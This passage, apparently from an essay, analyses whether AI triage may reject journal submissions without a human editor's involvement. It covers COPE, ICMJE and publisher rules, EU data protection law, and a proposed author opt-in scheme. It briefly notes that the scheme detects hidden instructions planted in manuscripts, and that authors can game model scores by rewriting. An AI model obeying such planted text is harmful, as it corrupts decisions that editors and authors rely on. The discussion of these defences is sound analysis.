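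One argument for human sign-off is that a named checker is useful even if they catch few errors. An author can ask the checker what they examined, and a checker who keeps finding sound papers among those flagged can warn the program chairs that the tool is faulty. "La Caixa" expects its readers to report this. Even a weak check catches some errors; the 30% checker saved 59 papers. A venue need not blame the checker for the errors that get through. The program chairs can accept responsibility, since they choose the software and decide how long people have to check its output.

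This is a good reply as long as the human check does not change how the venue uses the tool. Suppose the program chairs believe their checkers clear 90% of wrong flags, and therefore accept a looser setting that doubles the false positives from 196 to 392. They expect about 39 wrong rejections. If the checkers actually clear 30%, there will be about 274, more than the 196 that the original setting would have produced with no human check.

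## Who may decide: publishers' rules, the law and a proposed opt-in

A journal may have to keep its human checks even if it finds them too weak to be worth the time. Many publishers belong to the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors on misconduct and the fair handling of papers. COPE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in decision making* (2021) recommends that an editor take a direct part in any decision that determines a paper's outcome, and adds that an AI tool cannot accept or reject a paper alone.

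COPE issued this as a discussion document, not as formal policy, and limited the advice to AI as it stood then, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. Editors still rely on it. *From Detection to Disclosure* (2025), a post on the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, recommended it as a resource. *Now Is the Time for AI in Peer Review* (2026), on the same blog, criticized COPE for not yet having told reviewers clearly what they may do with AI.

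### Rules about decisions

COPE's rule covers AI but not simpler automation, such as a submission system that holds a manuscript because a file is missing. One of COPE's examples of a decision by AI is plagiarism software that triggers an automatic rejection without anyone verifying the overlap. But if a tool finds a recognisable face in a figure and no consent form, COPE lets the system ask the authors for the form. Using a triage score to stop a paper before an editor sees it therefore breaks the rule if the paper is effectively rejected, but not if the authors only have to supply something.

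The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, added a section called *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* in January 2026. The section does not ban decisions by AI, but it makes people responsible for reviewing any content that AI helps to generate. That content includes a model's written reasons for a rejection, so a strict reader could conclude that someone must check them before the author receives them. But a journal that used a private model and told authors about it could probably reject papers on the model's score alone without breaking ICMJE's rules.

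Publishers' policies are closer to COPE's. PLOS's *Ethical Publishing Practice* bars AI tools from serving as peer reviewers or "decision-issuing editors", and tells editors and reviewers not to use them to summarise or evaluate submissions. PLOS itself may upload unpublished papers to web-based tools during submission checks and editorial assessments. So a PLOS journal could not let software issue a rejection, but its staff could act on the software's result. The policy does not specify how closely they must examine the paper first.

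Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* similarly reserves the final decision for the editor, but the publisher's staff use AI to check papers for completeness and research integrity. A paper that fails one of these checks might never reach the academic editor. Elsevier promises human oversight of decisions but does not say who has to approve a failed check.

Frontiers, an open-access publisher, uses software called AIRA to run more than 40 checks on a manuscript. A human expert always makes the final decision, according to Frontiers' *Artificial intelligence*. But Frontiers also reports in *Research integrity* that its integrity team rejects around 45% of manuscripts before they reach handling editors or peer review. The department has 66 people, and one of the publisher's senior ethics staff, Marie Soulière, wrote COPE's document, so Frontiers presumably knows the rule well. Its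 statements are consistent if staff examine each of those papers, but they omit how long staff spend on a flagged paper and how often they overrule the software.

A rule that humans must make final decisions also leaves the earlier steps open to automation. Singh Chawla (2026), in *Neuroscience journal editor resigns over automation concerns*, describes how Michael Okun, an associate editor at a Frontiers journal, invited about six reviewers for a paper. The automated system, AIRA, then invited others, and two accepted who Okun says had no relevant expertise. When an expert Okun had invited later agreed to review, AIRA revoked the remaining invitations. Frontiers' chief executive editor, Frederick Fenter, replied that editors can pause automated invitations and that a human editor makes every accept and reject decision "without exception". Even so, an editor who relies on reviews by the wrong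 people has lost some control over the result.

Wiley's submission platform checks whether papers fit a journal's scope and looks for signs of paper mills, businesses that sell fake research, according to *Wiley’s AI resources for the peer review process* (2025) from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE). Wiley holds that an author's use of AI should not lead to automatic rejection, as UKSG's *New Wiley guidelines for researchers on responsible AI use* reports. This guideline restricts the reasons for rejecting a paper but does not address who may reject it. Rejecting papers by detector score, as the NeurIPS position-paper track did, would fit badly with the guideline, but letting a model reject a paper for weak methods would not conflict with it.

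### Disclosure, confidentiality and data protection law

Disclosure duties apply to a triage score whether or not it decides anything. COPE holds that authors have a right to know which steps are automated and where AI makes decisions, and wants publishers to explain how the algorithm produced its result. ICMJE asks editors and publishers to disclose which tool they used and for what purpose. A notice that "submissions undergo automated checks" would hardly meet either standard if a model could stop the paper.

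Disclosure matters to editors too. Okun told Singh Chawla that a fully automated system could be acceptable if the publisher were honest about it and did not put an editor's name on the result. But disclosure only lets an author choose another journal, which does not correct a wrong rejection.

Confidentiality rules govern where a manuscript may be sent. ICMJE forbids editors, reviewers and publishers from uploading a paper to an AI system that cannot assure confidentiality, unless the authors explicitly permit it. IOP Publishing, a physics publisher, forbids reviewers from uploading any part of a manuscript or having generative AI evaluate it. Elsevier gives editors private AI tools within its own systems and tells them not to upload manuscripts anywhere else.

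In *The promise and perils of AI use in peer review*, Hoch (2025) concedes that publishers may look hypocritical if they restrict reviewers' use of AI while exploring tools of their own. Hoch, who heads publication ethics at PLOS, answers that a publisher can keep confidential text out of training data by controlling where its tools run. This is a good reason to treat publishers' and reviewers' use of AI differently on confidentiality, but it has no bearing on who should decide, since a model that keeps manuscripts confidential can still reject a good paper.

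Data protection law might also apply. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Explicit consent is one of the exceptions, but even then the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, makes an automated decision when it produces a credit score if a lender draws strongly on that score in deciding whether to grant a loan. By analogy, a triage score that editors almost always follow might count as the decision, even if an editor's name is on the letter. But no court appears to have applied the ruling to desk rejection, and a judge would first have to decide whether rejection by one journal affects an author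 as seriously as being refused a loan.

### A proposal that lets authors choose

In *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences*, Boos (2026) proposes letting authors decide whether AI alone may reject their papers. Boos, an independent researcher, designed the screening system for a health sciences journal. Nobody has yet tried it on real manuscripts, and Boos describes its thresholds as working values.

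Software first removes hidden text and anything that identifies the authors. Three language models then score the paper from 1 ("reject") through 3 ("borderline") to 5 ("strong") on methodological rigour, statistical coherence, clarity and structure, and citation integrity. Papers that pass go to three human reviewers, who do not see the scores and so cannot be influenced by them. The editor sees both the scores and the reviews. If the software finds a hidden instruction, the paper goes to an editor whatever the author has chosen.

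At submission, the author picks one of two policies:

- Always human review, the default: the models can pass a paper or return it for revision, but they cannot reject it.
- AI-authorised rejection: the author agrees in advance that the models may reject the paper without any person seeing it.

All three models run on the journal's own computers. This meets the confidentiality rules about as well as any AI system could, but it limits the journal to AI models that fit on modest hardware. Boos suggests Gemma 3 and Qwen3, which date from 2025. Boos also cites Shen and colleagues, who had five open models guess which quarter of the journal rankings each of 200 transplantation papers belonged to. The best setup was right 35% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing among four equally common answers. Boos takes this result as support for keeping human judgement mandatory.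 It also counts against the AI-only option, which has no human judgement to fall back on. Newer open models may do much better, but a journal would need to test them on its own papers.

### A stricter test for authors who consent

By default, a paper passes if its 12 scores average at least 3.5 and no criterion averages below 2. If the author has opted in, the system first checks whether two or more models scored the same criterion below 3.5. If so, it rejects the paper regardless of the overall average.

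| Criterion | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methodological rigour | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Statistical coherence | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Clarity and structure | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Citation integrity | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The average is (10 × 5 + 2 × 3) ÷ 12 = 4.67. This paper goes to human reviewers under the default, but the models reject it under the opt-in. A 3 for clarity in Boos's rubric means a reader can understand the paper with effort, which is true of many published papers.

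Boos requires two low scores so that one model's off day cannot sink a paper. But each paper has four criteria, which give it four chances to fail. Suppose each model has a chance p of wrongly giving a sound paper 3 or less on any one criterion. If the models err independently, the chance that at least two of them do so on that criterion is:

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

If errors on different criteria are also independent, the chance of rejection is 1 − (1 − q)⁴. If the three models always make the same mistakes, two low scores are as likely as one, and the chance of rejection is 1 − (1 − p)⁴.

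| Chance of a low score from one model on one criterion | Sound papers rejected if models err independently | Sound papers rejected if models always agree |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 19% |
| 10% | 11% | 34% |
| 20% | 36% | 59% |

Real models would fall somewhere in between. Boos acknowledges that models trained on overlapping data may share blind spots, so the independent case is probably too optimistic.

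Under the opt-in, consenting authors would also nearly always get a pass or a rejection, and rarely a request to revise. If the models give whole-number scores, a paper that is not rejected has at most one score below 4 on each criterion. To average below 3.5, it would need one such score on at least three of the four criteria. Boos could make the test much safer by requiring two models to give a 1, the only score that the rubric labels "reject".

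### When the default works as a rejection

The routing rules do not guarantee Boos's claim that, under the default, every manuscript the author does not withdraw eventually reaches a person. A paper below the threshold goes back to the author, and the revised version faces the same models and threshold. Boos sets no limit on the number of rounds and gives the author no way to insist on an editor.

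A study of 40 patients with a rare disease might get a 2 for rigour from each model because the sample is small. If it got eight 4s and one 3 on the other three criteria, its overall average would be 3.42. The authors can tone down their conclusions, but they cannot easily find more patients. If the score for rigour stays at 2, they may revise the paper several times and then give up. The journal would record a withdrawal, and could truthfully report that its software had never rejected a paper under the default.

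Other authors would learn how to get papers past the models. Baumann and colleagues raised AI scores with a single automated rewrite based on an AI review, and Boos's default would give authors new AI feedback after every attempt. Persistent authors could therefore get weak papers through, while those who revised honestly but could not fix the underlying problem would still not pass.

A simple remedy would be to let the author send the paper to an editor after it has been returned once, with a short reply to the models' criticisms. The editor would then spend time only on papers whose authors thought the models were wrong.

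### Whether the consent is free

Boos's system lets authors refuse rejection by AI alone, but not AI screening itself. Both policies send the paper through the same three models, so an author who wants only people to judge it has to find another journal.

The main benefit Boos claims for the opt-in is privacy. Rejection can be painful and embarrassing, and Boos suggests it hurts less if no editor or reviewer has witnessed it. Boos admits there is no direct evidence for this and proposes testing it. But under the default, no person sees the papers that the models return either. The opt-in adds privacy only for papers that would pass the default threshold and then be rejected after human review.

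Another part of the design already provides most of this protection. The editor learns the authors' names only after approving the paper, so an editor could confirm a rejection without knowing whose paper it was, except perhaps in a small field where the editor might guess the authors from the topic.

Better feedback is a more convincing benefit. Boos cites a study of 266 desk-rejection letters, nearly 60% of which gave only a generic reason, such as that the paper did not meet the journal's criteria. Under the opt-in, authors would learn which criteria their paper had failed and why. But a journal can give the same explanation when an editor has confirmed the rejection, so authors need not give up human review to get it.

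Whether authors could freely refuse AI-only rejection depends on the consequences a journal attaches to their choice. Boos rules out making it the default but does not rule out rewarding authors who accept it, for instance with faster handling. A doctoral student who needs a publication before a thesis deadline might then feel unable to refuse. Boos also speaks of "the author" consenting, although most papers in the health sciences have several authors. A senior researcher could accept the risk on behalf of a student who would lose far more from a wrong rejection.

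Consent also has to be informed. Boos promises that authors will know exactly what they are giving up, but nobody has measured how often these models would reject a sound paper. Boos plans to test the system on papers with known outcomes, then compare AI-only, combined and human-only review in a live trial. Until a journal has such results, it cannot tell authors the rate of wrongful rejection, which is the most important fact for their choice.

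The journal could let authors who opted in ask for an editor to review the result once they have seen it. This would give them a way to correct a mistake, and those who valued privacy would not have to ask. Article 22 would require something similar if it applied.

### Whether the proposal fits COPE's rule

Boos says COPE forbids reviewers and editors from using generative AI to produce review reports, editorial assessments or publication decisions. The 2021 document, one of two COPE pages Boos cites for this, contains no such ban. Under it, AI may support an assessment, but an editor should take part in the decision. By that standard, the models may score papers, and the difficulty is what happens to papers that score badly.

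Boos offers three reasons why the design complies. The first is that the score resembles the output of existing screening tools such as SciScore and StatReviewer, which check how authors report their methods and statistics. But a low score in Boos's system stops the paper, while human decisions at journals that use those tools are, by Boos's own description, fully separate from what the tools report.

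Boos also argues that only people write the review report and make the publication decision. This is true of papers that pass screening, but no person writes a report or makes a decision on a paper that fails. Boos treats disclosure as COPE's core requirement, but COPE also asks for an editor's involvement, so a journal that does one must still do the other.

The default fits COPE's document fairly well for papers that pass or come back once for revision, because COPE accepts automated messages that ask authors for something. It fits less well if a paper comes back repeatedly with no route to an editor.

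The opt-in depends on a bolder argument. Boos argues that COPE's rule doesn't apply because no editor adopts or relies on the AI's judgement, so there is no editorial decision for the rule to cover. Boos compares this to an author privately deciding not to submit yet. On this reading, a journal could avoid a rule that requires an editor by not involving one. COPE's plagiarism example counts against this reading, because there too the software rejects a paper that no editor has examined.

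Boos's reading has some merit, because authors may revise and resubmit, which makes the outcome less final than most rejections. The comparison with not submitting would be accurate if authors could read the scores and submit anyway. The software would then be giving advice before submission, and COPE could hardly object to that. But as the system is designed, the journal has already received the paper when its software rejects it.

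Boos concedes that this interpretation is risky and advises any journal that adopts the opt-in to explain its position publicly. Because COPE's document is not formal policy, a journal might face no penalty for disagreeing with it. A PLOS journal would have less freedom, because its publisher's policy bars AI from acting as an editor who issues decisions.

### Four ways to divide the work

A journal could require human sign-off on every rejection, require it only for judgements of merit, let authors opt out of it, or automate rejections and rely on audits and appeals. A hypothetical journal makes these options easier to compare.

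Its software proposes 600 rejections a year: 200 for broken rules, of which 4 are wrong, and 400 for lack of merit, of which 40 are wrong. An editor takes two minutes to check a rule and catches every mistake, but takes ten minutes to check merit and catches only half of the mistakes. In the opt-in row, a quarter of authors accept AI-only rejection, spread evenly across all types of case.

In the last row, half of the wrongly rejected authors appeal, as do a tenth of the other rejected authors. The editor spends ten minutes on each appeal and grants three-quarters of the deserved ones. Someone also audits 60 rejections, spending ten minutes on each.

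| Option | Journal's hours | Wrong rejections left | Who bears the remaining errors | What authors can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-off on all rejections | 73 | 20 | Authors whose papers the editor misjudges | Appeal to the journal and ask the editor for reasons |
| Sign-off on merit only | 67 | 24 | The same authors, plus 4 with wrong rule flags | Show that the paper follows the rule |
| Author opt-in | 55 | 26 | Authors who consented bear 11 of the 26 | Revise and face the models again, under Boos's rules |
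| Automation with audit and appeal | 23 | about 28 | Mostly authors who do not appeal | Appeal to a person after the rejection |

Dropping sign-off for rule checks saves less than seven hours and adds four wrong rejections. Preventing each one takes 100 minutes, which is well worth it under the break-even rule for human checks. A journal could save the time more safely by having the software return the paper for correction instead of rejecting it. COPE already accepts such requests, and an author can add a missing statement in an afternoon.

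Checking merit takes 67 of the 73 hours and more than three hours per paper saved. Many authors would still lose more than that from a wrong rejection. The delay is also modest. Boos cites an average of 91 days to a first decision across fields, but only about 11 days for a desk rejection in medicine. If editors confirmed the software's rejections at that pace, authors would wait days longer for the news.

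But the value of sign-off depends on editors staying attentive. In *Strategic Insights Into Editor Engagement With AI-Assisted Tools*, Waymouth, Slater and colleagues report that handling editors' engagement with an AI check that flags manuscripts for further verification declined. If editors at the invented journal caught a quarter of the wrong merit rejections instead of half, 30 would remain, slightly more than with appeals. The journal would need the designs that make a check effective, but its published rule would not show whether it used them.

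Appeals seem to require little work from the journal mainly because authors do much of it. If writing an appeal takes two hours, the 78 appeals take authors 156 hours, more than twice the time the journal would need to sign off every rejection. The number of mistakes corrected also depends heavily on who appeals. If wrongly rejected authors appeal no more often than other rejected authors, about 41 of the 44 mistakes remain. Researchers new to publishing are probably less likely to challenge a journal, so more of these mistakes may affect them.

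An author who wants to appeal also needs to know how to do so and on what grounds. EASE's *Recommendations on the Use of AI in Scholarly Communication* (2024) advises journals to explain in their AI policies how authors can appeal decisions made under them. COPE expects the author to show how the process was flawed or unfair, which is difficult if the author has only a score. A journal that relies on appeals should therefore send the model's reasons with every rejection. Even then, it would depart from COPE's recommendation, which calls for an editor to be involved in the original decision as well as a right to appeal.

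Compared with full sign-off, the opt-in saves the hypothetical journal 18 hours but results in six more wrong rejections. Those errors affect people who agreed to the risk, which matters morally if their consent was free and informed. But the journal would learn little from the errors, because under Boos's rules no editor sees the papers and the authors cannot appeal.

Boos hopes that periodic audits will fill this gap. The system would log every score and explanation, and someone would look for bias across many rejections without reading the papers. Such an audit might find that the models reject 60% of qualitative studies and 30% of clinical trials, but someone would have to read the papers to know whether the qualitative studies were worse. A journal could ask authors who opt in whether an outside auditor may read their anonymised paper later, which would preserve most of the privacy.

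Bias against particular groups of authors would be even harder to detect. Boos keeps authors' identities in an encrypted record that unlocks only when the editor approves a paper, so an auditor could not check whether the models reject more papers from one country than from another. To allow that check, the journal would have to change the design so that the auditor, but not the editors, could see rejected authors' countries.
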